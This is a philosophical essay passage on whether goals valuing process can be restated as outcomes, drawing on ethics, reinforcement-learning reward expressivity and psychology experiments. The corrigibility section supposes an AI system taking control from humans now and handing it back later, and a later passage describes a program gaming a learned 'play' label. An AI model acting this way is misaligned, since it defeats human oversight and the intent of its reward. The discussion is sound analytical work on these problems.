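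Their demand seems reasonable, and ordinary knowledge of manners partly meets it. If the guest leaves the comfortable chair because he doesn't want to be greedy, we would expect him to take it once everyone else has sat down, and also to leave the largest slice of cake. If he does neither, we have probably misdescribed what he cares about. We could still find a ranking that fits his choices, but it would only be a list of what he had done.

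### The same verdicts for different reasons

A ranking that predicts all of someone's choices may not give the reasons for them. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2017) try to represent both. They describe a moral theory by stating which properties of the options matter in each context and how they matter, whereas a ranking built from the theory's verdicts shows only which options come out on top.

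One theory might require people to produce as much happiness as they can, and another to leave as little possible happiness unproduced as they can. If three options would produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the third is right under the first theory because its total is the largest. It is also right under the second, because the options fall short of the best one available by 20, 40 and 0 units. The theories will agree in every situation of this kind, but the first ranks an option by its own total and the second by how it compares with the alternatives. Dietrich and List call this kind of gap the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", meaning that verdicts about right and wrong don't settle which theory produced them.

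This limits what the recipe can prove. If a consequentialist constructs a ranking that matches a climber's choices exactly, he has shown that she chooses as if she were maximising something, but she may have been thinking about the rock rather than any ranking. Brown makes no stronger claim, since his definition doesn't cover why actions are right. Other consequentialists want the goodness of outcomes to explain what we should do, so it matters to them whether the ranking gives the right reasons.

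### Wanting to act

Paul Hurley thinks that counting the process as part of the outcome usually gives the wrong reasons for acting. *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes* imagines a student who arrives at university with sensible ideas about acting for good reasons and is then taught to think in terms of outcomes. In her philosophy of mind class, she learns that wanting to do something is, strictly speaking, wanting it to be the case that she does it. She is told that this makes desires simpler to understand, because a desire can then be an attitude to a proposition, as a belief is. Hurley argues that the change replaces reasons for acting with reasons to bring it about that one acts.

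Suppose a man has insulted his brother. If he wants to apologise, he sees the insult as a reason to do so. If he only wants it to be the case that he apologises, his reason might be that their mother will stop complaining, and he could pay a friend to pester him until he gives in. He may say the same words in either case, but his brother would probably think more of the apology if the man wanted to give it.

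The grammatical difference between "wanting to" and "wanting that" isn't enough to support the whole argument. A woman can still want to climb when she sets an alarm to make sure that she does. She may also want it to be true that she climbs for no further reason. Hurley's distinction matters most when the reason for acting is something that has already happened, such as an insult or a promise.

Hurley's example of voting shows where such reasons can disappear. One vote almost never decides an election, so a theory on which only the winner matters implies that each citizen should stay at home if voting is at all inconvenient. It may be best for most people to vote, but according to such a theory that only gives someone a reason to encourage the belief that people should vote, or to fine those who don't, and not a reason to vote. Hurley rejects this conclusion and takes it as a sign that the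 theory has gone wrong.

A defender of comprehensive outcomes can easily reply that doing one's share is part of the outcome. This gives people a reason to vote, but an odd one. Most voters go because there is an election and they are citizens, not to add an instance of doing one's share to the world.

### Muñoz's objection and Portmore's reply

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that counting actions as part of the outcome removes the main reason for being a consequentialist. He begins with a well-known case in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think it would be wrong to push him. A consequentialist can agree by saying that killing him is so bad in itself that the outcome is worse than if the five had died. Muñoz accepts that this gives the right verdict, but asks why someone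 who believes it would still be a consequentialist.

He thinks people find consequentialism attractive because it seems absurd that producing the best outcome could be wrong. That seems absurd only if acting is nothing more than producing an outcome. But if that is all acting is, one action can't be worse than another with the same effects.

Muñoz illustrates this with a villain who can make people disappear at will. In one case, five people are about to disappear, and he saves them by making a sixth person, who was in no danger, disappear instead. In the other, all six are about to disappear, and he can save either the five or the one, so he saves the five. In both cases, five people survive, one disappears, and the villain makes no physical movement. Someone who thinks the first case is worse must be judging it by something other than the outcome, such as the fact that the sixth person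 was safe until he acted.

Muñoz calls reasons of this kind responsive, because they come from the situation the agent is already in, such as a promise she has made or a right that someone has. He compares them with reasons for belief. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, you may have a reason to get yourself hypnotised, but you have no evidence that it is true. What you believe should depend on how things are, and the same seems to hold for some actions. If so, it no longer seems absurd that an action with the best outcome could be wrong.

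This objection applies more strongly to respect than to play. A doctor who leaves his patient alone is responding to her refusal, just as the climber who carries her friend's father's ashes to the summit is responding to his request. Someone who plays with a toy need not be responding to anyone, so she could say fairly naturally that she wants an afternoon in which she plays with it.

Portmore answers the claim about action in a passage that Muñoz quotes. He says that people who act intentionally always aim to make the world go a certain way, but that the aim can be simply that they perform the action, as when someone runs just for the sake of running. Every action then has an outcome to aim at, even if nothing is left of it afterwards. Muñoz replies that this can't explain why killing is worse than letting die. Killing produces a killing and letting die produces a letting die, but these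 outcomes differ only because the actions already differed.

Portmore can explain where the difference comes from. On his view, you have most reason to prefer the outcome in which you don't push the man, because pushing him would be disrespectful. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, he combines consequentialism with Kant's idea that persons are ends in themselves. *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post on Daily Nous, defends a similar position. It defines act-consequentialism as a ranking of the worlds people could bring about, together with a requirement to bring about the highest-ranked one, and deontology as the view that there are constraints, which ultimately rest on our duty to respect persons. A theory can meet both definitions if respect for persons determines the ranking.

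On this reply, the doctor can still give her refusal as his reason for ranking leaving her alone above connecting her. But her refusal would be just as good a reason to leave her alone without the ranking, so it is unclear what the ranking adds. It might help him compare a small risk of ignoring someone's wishes with a large risk of letting her die. Muñoz would say that by giving the refusal weight of its own, Portmore has admitted a responsive reason and given up what made consequentialism attractive. They disagree partly about the word "consequentialist", which Muñoz reserves for people who explain right and wrong entirely by how good outcomes are.

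### Choices, reasons and guidance

Comprehensive outcomes, which include how a result comes about, can account for the climber's choices. If her goal is to reach the summit by climbing the real ridge herself, she ranks the climb above the helicopter, the motorised suit and the simulator, and an injection that tires her legs doesn't change that ranking. But to account for everyone's choices, outcomes sometimes have to include what else was available or what other people would have done. The more such details we include without an independent reason, the less the ranking helps us predict what a person will do next.

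This description also keeps her reason for going, because climbing the ridge herself is what she would mention if asked why she went. Saying that the man who apologises wants a world containing his apology leaves out more of his reasons, because it omits the insult. We can add the insult to the outcome, but he would much rather not have insulted his brother, so he isn't trying to bring about a world in which he did so and then apologised.

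Whether a comprehensive outcome can guide anyone's actions depends on how we arrived at it. A candidate who tells her staff that she wants to win fairly has told them not to bribe the election officials, even if she never mentioned bribery. But if we make a ranking by listing her verdicts and putting the options she approves on top, her staff can't use it until she has given those verdicts. The climber's guide couldn't use a ranking made this way either, and would still have to ask the climber how much help she wants.

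## Formal results on goals over states and over histories

To make a computer pursue a goal, a programmer has to write the goal in a form the program can use. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, the usual form is a reward, a number for each action in each state. The program's goal is to make the total reward as large as possible. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described this way.

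A reward is Markov if it depends only on the present state, the action and perhaps the next state, and not on how the agent reached the present state. Programs often discount later rewards, so that a reward counts for a little less with each step the agent waits for it.

A Markov reward can express some preferences that a value on end states can't. The climber who prefers climbing to staying at home, and staying at home to flying, can assign a reward of 10 to setting off on foot, 3 to staying in and 1 to boarding the helicopter. No value on final locations could fit those preferences, because climbing and flying end in the same place. She can also give a point to every move she enjoys. Adding up rewards along the way therefore covers some goals valued for the process, and computer scientists have worked out which goals it leaves out.

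### Sharing the lead

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine that Alice has a task in mind for Bob, who learns only from the rewards she sets. Her task might be a set of acceptable policies (rules that pick one action for each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. For each kind of task, they found examples that no Markov reward can express.

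Their main example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. Suppose, similarly, that two roped climbers have a lower and an upper pitch to climb, and on each one the first climber either leads, which means going first and taking more of the risk, or follows her partner. She wants to share the leading fairly, so she should lead exactly one pitch, but she doesn't mind which. They both reach the foot of the upper pitch, and then the top, whether she leads or follows on the lower one.

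Let the rewards for leading and following be a and b on the lower pitch, and c and d on the upper pitch.

| Lower pitch | Upper pitch | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | Follows | a + d | Yes |
| Follows | Leads | b + c | Yes |
| Leads | Leads | a + c | No |
| Follows | Follows | b + d | No |

The two acceptable totals together add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of a, b, c and d can make both acceptable totals larger than both unacceptable ones. Discounting the upper pitch multiplies c and d by the same factor, which leaves the two sums equal.

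This proof assumes that her choice on the lower pitch doesn't affect what comes next. Abel and colleagues say their example is impossible no matter how the actions lead from one state to another. Roughly, if both acceptable policies are best, both actions must be best in each state, so every combination of these actions across states is best too.

The climber's goal is hard to express because she would accept either way of sharing. If she specifically wanted to lead the lower pitch and follow on the upper one, she could set a and d to 1 and b and c to 0. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can make any single policy of this kind the best one. We can give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. Like the recipe for restating moral theories as rankings of outcomes, this gets the right choices by listing them.

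Tasks that no Markov reward fits seem to be common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of the environments, some sets had no matching reward, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble human goals, but a person can often be fair in very different ways.

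In another of their examples, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so they always earn the same reward. This matters for Pettit's account of respect, on which a doctor who leaves his patient alone on a Friday respects her only if he would also have left her alone on a Thursday. If the case begins and ends on Friday, no reward can favour the respectful doctor over one who leaves her alone only because he wants to go home. But if the case had some chance of falling on a Thursday, a reward could distinguish them by penalising a doctor who did not leave her alone that day.

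### Which preferences fit

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They consider preferences between histories, and between gambles that lead to different histories. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of expected utility:

- The person can compare any two gambles, even if only to say that they are equally good.
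- Her preferences don't go round in circles.
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- If she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone who meets these conditions has a utility function on histories, and we can always turn it into a reward that depends on the history. The reward for each step is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. For example, if the climber has led the lower pitch, following on the upper one earns 1 and leading it earns 0. If she has followed on the lower pitch, leading the upper one earns 1 and following on it earns 0.

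A Markov reward requires one more condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose a step t could come before either of two histories, A and B. Then the condition is that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. So an earlier step can make the difference between A and B matter less, but can't reverse it. The climber breaks this condition. After leading the lower pitch she prefers following to leading, which requires u(follow) to be greater than u(lead). After following on the lower pitch she prefers leading, which requires the opposite. Nothing about this is irrational. People who care about fairness or variety often want to do something because they haven't just done it.

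The four standard conditions are also open to dispute. The climber who couldn't compare a hard route in the rain with an easy one in sunshine violates the condition that any two gambles can be compared, though Sen would still allow her to choose. A doctor who thinks no number of extra years of life could justify even a small risk of forcing treatment on someone violates the condition on intermediate gambles.

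Skalse and Abate ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly, which is a stricter test than whether it ranks the best policy first. They use the stricter test because programs seldom find the best policy. They found that a single Markov reward can combine several aims only by adding them up with fixed weights. The doctor who puts respect first and length of life second can't use such a sum, because whatever weight he gives to respect, some gain in years will outweigh a small enough chance of disrespect.

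They found a similar problem with attitudes to risk. A cautious agent might prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. We can't generally produce such caution by adjusting the reward for each step, because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already gained.

The same difficulty arises without any risk for the walker who enjoys each lap half as much as the one before. She wants to walk three laps and then stop, but she makes each decision at her front door. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward always has a best policy that does the same thing whenever the agent is in the same state. If the state records only where she is, under that policy she either sets out every time or never does, so no reward can make three laps the only best plan.

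Skalse and Abate also discuss modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction that you should always be able to return to the start. A cautious climber might want this on a ridge, even if she never turns back. If she knows the ridge, she can penalize every place with no retreat, but on another ridge those penalties would be in the wrong places. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task can be expressed as an ordinary reward in any one environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. A doctor who wants his patient to remain able to choose has a goal of this kind. He can't specify which acts would take away her choices until he knows what choices the hospital gives her.

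### Adding a memory

The climber can share the leading if her state includes whether she led or followed on the lower pitch. "At the foot of the upper pitch, having led" and "at the foot of the upper pitch, having followed" are then different states. She can assign a reward of 1 to following in the first and to leading in the second, which makes the reward Markov again. Similarly, the walker can stop after three laps if her state includes how many she has walked.

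We could put the whole history into the state, but that is seldom practical. If each step can go ten ways, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of twenty steps, and a program could hardly learn from each one separately. It is more useful to keep only the part of the history that the goal depends on.

A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced, does this with a small set of memory states. A labelling function marks relevant events, and each label can change the memory state and produce a reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to visit one office, then another, and then return to where it started. The robot receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing these steps in order.

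We can build a machine for "reach the summit on foot" with three memory states and the labels "carried", "summit" and "hut". The climber starts at the hut with the memory state "on foot".

| Memory state | Label | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | Carried | Carried | 0 |
| On foot | Summit | Done | 10 |
| Carried | Hut | On foot | 0 |
| Carried | Summit | Carried | 0 |
| Done | Any | Done | 0 |

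If nothing in the table applies, the memory state stays the same and the reward is 0. A climber who walks up the ridge earns 10. One who flies earns nothing, but she can fly back to the hut and start again on foot. A flight that reaches the summit in a single step would produce two labels at once, so the designer also has to specify that "carried" comes first.

Krug and Neider show that pairing each state of the environment with each memory state makes such a reward Markov. If the mountain has five places, pairing them with the three memory states gives fifteen states. Leaving aside discounting, a history is worth 10 if it ends in the memory state "done" and 0 otherwise, so a value on end states is enough for this goal once they include the memory state. Such an end state is a comprehensive outcome in Sen's sense, but it leaves out nearly everything about the process.

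An ordinary reward machine can't count without limit because it has a fixed number of memory states. Suppose a climber promises to spend as many days with her family as she spends on expeditions. If no expedition lasts more than 30 days, a machine can have a memory state for every number of days she might owe them. But if the days she owes can grow without limit, no finite number of states is enough.

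Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, deal with this by letting the machine store variables. In their example, a robot goes some distance north and must then go the same distance south. The machine stores the first distance, whatever it is, and compares it with the next move. Goals can then depend on counting or on details of earlier events, but the machine may need infinitely many memory states. Someone still has to specify what the relevant events look like.

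### Labels for play and respect

The label "carried" is easy to apply to a helicopter ride, but harder to apply when the guide pulls so hard on the rope that the climber hardly needs her arms. The machine's designer has to decide how much help is too much when choosing the labels. Grietzer's idea of promoting mathematics mathematically would need a label for doing mathematics, and he admits it is hard to say where mathematics begins and ends.

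Krug and Neider replace these labels with formulas about the variables a program already observes. For example, a formula might be true when the climber's height is over 3,000 metres and no engine is running. They also have a method for learning the machine itself from the rewards a program receives. But this method only works if the environment already gives the right rewards, and it can't do that for play if nobody can tell when a child is playing.

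People can often tell when a child is playing, so a designer could film children with blocks, ask parents which films show play, and train a program to recognise it. Its labels might be quite accurate for children who don't know about them. But rewarding another program for getting the "play" label would encourage it to do whatever looks playful, such as knocking over a tower every few minutes. A child who did that to collect points would no longer be playing in Ridge's sense, because she wouldn't be doing it for fun.

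We could instead ask the person. If a climber tells us each evening whether she was climbing playfully, a machine can count the playful days. But each day's label then depends on her answer, and she can't use that label to decide how to climb.

"Done out of respect" is harder still. A label that depends only on what happens on Friday must apply to both the respectful doctor and the one who wants to go home, or to neither. To tell them apart, it would have to depend on the doctor's reasons or on what he would have done in other circumstances. We could learn what he does in other circumstances by watching him on other days, but the label would then describe his policy and not just how he treated this patient.

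### The form of a goal and its meaning

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares goals to sentences. Different rewards can lead to the same ranking of policies, just as different sentences can have the same meaning. Abel and Ho suggest that a reward is the form of a goal and that the preferences it represents are its meaning. Asking whether a Markov reward can represent a goal is then like asking whether a language can express a given meaning.

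Goals with similar meanings can differ in how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho give the example of someone who wants to eat out less. She might do better with the goal of cooking at home more, because starting a plan from one dish is easier than starting from all the restaurants she could avoid. The two goals aren't quite equivalent, since she could also eat out less by skipping dinner.

Adding smaller goals can also accidentally change the meaning of a larger one. Abel and Ho describe a runner training for a marathon who tries to beat her previous day's time. Suppose she gets a point for every minute she gains on a training loop and loses nothing for getting slower. She can alternate between 50 and 45 minutes and collect 5 points on every second run without improving overall. If she also loses a point for every minute she gets slower, the points add up to her overall improvement, and alternating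 earns nothing. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards must take roughly this form to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment.

This distinction fits two of the three tests of loss well. A restated goal that ranks every policy as the original did leads to the same choices, and its form affects how well it guides someone. It is less clear where the third test, reasons, belongs. In Stocker's example, Smith visits a friend in hospital out of duty. He might make the same visits in all circumstances as a man who acted out of affection. If the meaning of a goal is just a preference between policies, the two men have the same goal, though the friend would probably think their goals differ.

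### Future states and other preferences

Steven Byrnes, the commenter with the pizza example, makes a broader distinction in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. Some preferences are about the state of the world after a course of action ends, usually long after. Others can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. He thinks people have both kinds and that an AI system could too.

His main example concerns whether people can switch off an AI system or change its goals. "The humans will ultimately wind up in control" is a preference about a future state, and a system could satisfy it by taking control now and giving it back much later. "The humans will remain in control" rules that out. The difference matters just as much to a patient. If a doctor sedates her for a month of dialysis and then lets her make her own decisions, she is in control at the end, but the doctor hasn't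 respected her wishes.

Byrnes originally called the other kind "preferences over trajectories". A commenter objected that these are still preferences about consequences in the physical world, and are perhaps the purest form of consequentialism, so Byrnes changed the wording. The commenter seems right about the word "consequence", but the difference between end states and histories remains.

Byrnes also cites Rohin Shah's observation that any behaviour is optimal under some preference over whole histories. A preference about future states is easier to test, because it rules out paying to swap one pizza for another and then paying to swap back. This makes it a more informative hypothesis about what a person wants, but doesn't make it more accurate.

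Another commenter pointed out that future states contain records. If someone writes every event in a logbook, a preference about a climb can become a preference about what the book will contain. The reward machine's memory is a very short logbook of this kind, and it works as long as only the relevant events can change it. A forged entry in the summit book, like a false memory, would give the climber the record without the climb. The commenter anticipated this objection and argued that the world is full of records, which nobody could secretly change all at once and consistently. That may be true, but the risk of being exposed by other records is not why the climber refuses to forge the entry.

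The commenter who objected to Byrnes's wording also thought that being able to switch something off is a matter of what would happen if you tried. He suggested a definition that allows for this. Let π be a policy and d(π) the history it produces. A way of valuing policies, U, is consequentialist if there is a value v on histories such that

U(π) = v(d(π)) for every policy π.

A value on policies can be restated as a value on histories if and only if policies that produce the same history always have equal value. The condition for restating a value on histories as a value on end states is of the same kind. The climber's preference for walking up can be restated as a value on histories, because walking and flying are different histories. Pettit's idea of respect can't always be, because the two doctors can produce the same history on Friday. To find out which doctor she has, the patient would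 need to know how he behaves when respecting her requires him to give something up.

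## What experiments show about the value of process

Economists can use money to test how people behave when respecting someone's wishes is against their own interests, something a patient can't easily do with her doctor. Psychologists can watch what people do once an activity stops earning a reward. Researchers can also ask people about hypothetical choices, such as whether to enter Nozick's experience machine. For over thirty years, philosophers mostly relied on Nozick's expectation that people would refuse, and on their own reactions.

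### Leaving the machine instead of entering it

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to enter an experience machine because they want to keep the life they already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the offer. He asked 72 undergraduates to imagine learning that, because of a mix-up, their brains had been in an experience machine all their lives, and to say whether they would unplug. There were three versions, each given to 24 students. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when they were told nothing about their real life, and 50% when they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, but only 13% when they would be in a maximum-security prison.

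De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Status quo bias is psychologists' term for an inappropriate preference for things staying the same. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also suggests risk aversion as a possible explanation, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the prison figure with the large majority who refuse to enter the machine, but someone who cares about reality could still prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell. The version with no description is a fairer comparison, and it split the students 13 to 11. Reversing the offer also doesn't remove the bias toward the status quo. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the bias then favors the machine.

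Basil Smith objected in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011) that leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you know. A woman who stays for her husband's sake may be wrong about what he is, but she wants to continue a particular marriage, not just avoid change. Which marriage it is depends on its past, so if we want to know whether people value histories, we shouldn't dismiss this attachment as a bias.

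Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested how much the status quo matters. He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students questionnaires, each with one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's scenario, 66 (84%) refused the machine. In another scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. About 55% of the students who read this scenario thought the machine would be best for Boris.

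Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of workshop slides, breaks the difference down into steps:

| What changes | Rise in acceptance |
|---|---|
| Weijers rewrites Nozick's scenario to remove distractions | 16 points |
| The student chooses for a stranger | 12 points |
| The stranger has already spent half his life in the machine | 12 points |

Only the last step isolates the effect of the status quo. But people are probably less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own, so the status quo may also explain part of the second step. On these figures, it explains between 12 and 24 of the original 84 points of refusal, or between one-seventh and two-sevenths. Weijers had made the last comparison a year earlier with students in Wellington and also found a 12-point difference, though it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

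These surveys mainly concern one of the three tests of loss, the one about choices. Weijers also asked students to explain their answers, which gives some evidence about their reasons. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine ignored something he had stipulated, for example by worrying that it would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39% of the laypeople who did, also failed to imagine the case as stipulated. One philosopher refused because a girlfriend would be sad.

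Many people who turn down the experience machine apparently want contact with particular people, and reality without those people appeals to them much less. In 2018, Weijers asked 140 American adults to imagine being offered a machine in which they would meet no real people, and 42% thought they should accept. He asked another 101 to imagine the same offer after all their family and friends had gone into machines of their own. They would never see their family and friends again whether or not they accepted, but the machine would supply enhanced copies. In this group, 68% thought they should accept.

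### When both lives are equally happy

Boris's choice is a flawed test of hedonism because the machine offers him a far more enjoyable life. Someone could think reality is good for its own sake and still send him into the machine for the pleasure. Rowland therefore gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy and live equally long either way. Seventy-three (90%) said he should choose reality. Of the eight who didn't, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

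Participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, but this omission was less serious than the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests by calling it a severe mistake. People who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and only one of the 73 participants wrote that it made no difference.

A more serious problem is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality. Even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should advise him to choose it, because nothing is lost if she is right and he gains something if she is wrong. The survey can therefore show that people prefer reality when all else is equal, but not that they would give up much for it. Together with Weijers's result, it suggests that most people give reality some weight, but that enough pleasure outweighs it for about half of them.

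These experiments don't separate being in the real world from doing things oneself, and the second matters more for process-valued goals. Weijers's two rounds of questionnaires come close to separating them, though by accident. In the first round, he told students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions. In the second, he told them that people only felt as if they did, and didn't really do the things they experienced. The difference is much like that between a climbing simulator that responds to the climber's moves and one that plays back a recording. About 60% of students sent Boris into the machine in the first round, and about 55% in the second. We would expect a difference in this direction if people care about acting for themselves, but with samples this size it could easily be chance.

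Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven changed the offer in another way in *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018). In their study, 29% of participants accepted the machine, while 53% accepted a pill that would provide the pleasant experiences instead. A pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes, which may explain some of the rise. But the pill also tests something different, because it lets people go on seeing and acting in the world as before. A climber could take it and still climb. People who refused the pill may have wanted their feelings to suit what was happening to them, as Yudkowsky did when he turned down the joy of a discovery he hadn't made.

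### Paying to keep a decision

People lose nothing by how they answer a questionnaire about Boris. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) used real money to test whether people value deciding for its own sake. This is hard to measure because people usually have good practical reasons for wanting to decide. For example, they may know their own interests better than anyone else does, or distrust the other person.

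In the experiment, one player, the principal, could either take charge of a project or leave it to another player, the agent. Whoever was in charge chose how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. The principal stated the minimum effort he would require from the agent before handing over control. At that minimum, he should find keeping control and handing it over equally attractive.

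Each of these options amounts to a lottery, with certain chances of winning certain sums. In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers asked the principal how much guaranteed money each lottery was worth to him, without reminding him of the game or of who would be in charge. If he wanted control only for the money it would bring, he should value the two lotteries equally. If not,

value of his own lottery + value of deciding = value of the agent's lottery.

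Suppose a participant values his own lottery at 50 and the agent's at 60, but was indifferent between them when his own came with control. Control itself was then worth 10 to him. His attitude to risk can't explain the gap, because it is already reflected in the values he gives both lotteries. Distrust of the agent can't explain it either, because the agent's lottery assumes a fixed level of effort.

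A large majority of principals valued control in this way, and on average the agent's lottery had to be worth about a sixth more before they would give it up. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Buffat and colleagues in 2023, who got very similar results for individuals. They also tested teams, and found that those whose members agreed easily often put no measurable extra value on control, while those that quarrelled put a very high value on it.

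So a ranking of monetary results matches these people's choices only once it also includes who decided. The experiment gives less evidence about their reasons. Later experiments in France and Japan found little sign that people want power over the other player or want to avoid depending on him. By contrast, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) found that people dislike having others affect what they earn.

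*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* found that about 14% of participants resisted help even when the would-be helper couldn't see them do it, so they weren't trying to send a message. The paper concludes that they must have wanted to be the author of the solution. They may instead have disliked interference by another person, which an experiment could check by letting chance correct their answers. The paper also cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), who found that people often reject an algorithm that predicts better than they do, but will use it if they can adjust its results a little. Some people apparently want a part in the process without needing to control all of it.

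A patient who refuses dialysis also wants the decision to be hers, but she is giving up several years of life for it. Her doctor can't infer how much the decision is worth to her from an average premium of a sixth in a laboratory game.

### Making things and making an effort

*The IKEA Effect* (Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely, 2012) reports experiments on how much people will pay for things they have made. In one, some participants assembled a plain storage box, while others could inspect a box that somebody else had assembled. The builders bid 78 cents on average to keep their box, and the others bid 48 cents. In another experiment, people folded paper frogs and cranes and bid about 23 cents for their own, but other people would pay only 5 cents for them. People who hadn't made any origami would pay 27 cents for an expert's.

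A bid for a box measures what someone thinks the box is worth, so these bids don't show that people valued making the boxes. By the time a builder bids, the making is over whether she wins or not. She might bid more because she has handled the box more, or because she takes pride in it. The origami makers also expected other people to value their frogs as highly as they did. That suggests they overrated the frogs, since someone who knew she was paying for a souvenir of her own work wouldn't expect strangers to value it as highly.

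The result mattered too. When people built a Lego model and then took it apart, the extra value disappeared. In an experiment with storage boxes, those who finished bid $1.46 on average, while those who had to stop just before the end bid only 59 cents. An unfinished box is a worse box, but the builders could have completed it in a moment. Both the labour and the finished object seem to be needed, which fits the carpenter who would rather make one sound table than have a factory table and a week of practice joints.

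Norton and his colleagues didn't ask how much people would pay to do the assembling. A researcher could test this directly by offering a builder an identical box and a few cents for the one she made, and on another day offering her a choice between a finished box and the parts. Someone who refuses the swap cares about the box's history. If she also chooses the parts, she probably likes building.

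Effort can make people value something more even when they haven't made anything. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some college women read embarrassing words aloud before they could join a discussion group. The discussion was very dull, but these women rated it more highly than women who had got in easily did. Aronson and Mills thought the women had talked themselves into liking it to justify what they had gone through. If the same explanation applies to climbing, a climber may enjoy a hard ridge partly because she doesn't want to think she has wasted a day.

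*Rewarding Cognitive Effort Increases the Intrinsic Value of Mental Labor* (Clay et al., 2022) suggests that people can come to like effort itself. The researchers paid some participants according to how hard they worked on a mental task, and paid others without regard to effort. Everyone then chose how difficult a set of arithmetic problems to attempt, with no extra pay for harder ones. Those paid for effort earlier tended to choose harder problems. They may have come to associate effort with money, but many lasting tastes start that way. MacIntyre's chess player, who first played for sweets, could have learnt to enjoy difficult positions in the same way.

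### Turning an activity into a means

Rewards can also have the opposite effect. In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the researchers put the pens back in the classroom, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how long each child spent with them.

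| Group | Share of free time spent drawing later |
|---|---|
| Expected the certificate | 8.6% |
| Got it as a surprise | 18.1% |
| Got no certificate | 16.7% |

The first two groups both ended the first session with drawings and the same certificate, but the children had been drawing for different reasons. A description of the table, the drawings and the certificates at the end of that session wouldn't tell us which children would lose interest. The children who expected a certificate also drew worse pictures, perhaps because they were hurrying to finish them. So making drawing a means to a certificate affected both how they drew and what they chose to do later.

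Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments of this kind in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1999). People who were rewarded for taking part in an activity later chose to spend less time on it than people who weren't. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, so the average rewarded person spent less time on the activity than about two-thirds of the unrewarded group. Rewards for finishing or for doing well had slightly smaller effects. Praise increased the time by 0.33 standard deviations.

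Judy Cameron and her colleagues have long disputed how generally rewards harm intrinsic motivation. Their *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: The Myth Continues* (2001) found that rewards increased the time people spent on tasks that had bored them at first, and that on interesting tasks the harm depended on what people had to do for the reward. Both sides nonetheless find that expected prizes can put people off something they already enjoy. The children in Lepper's study loved drawing before anyone offered them a certificate, but the child in MacIntyre's example didn't want to play chess at all, so sweets may do no harm in such a case.

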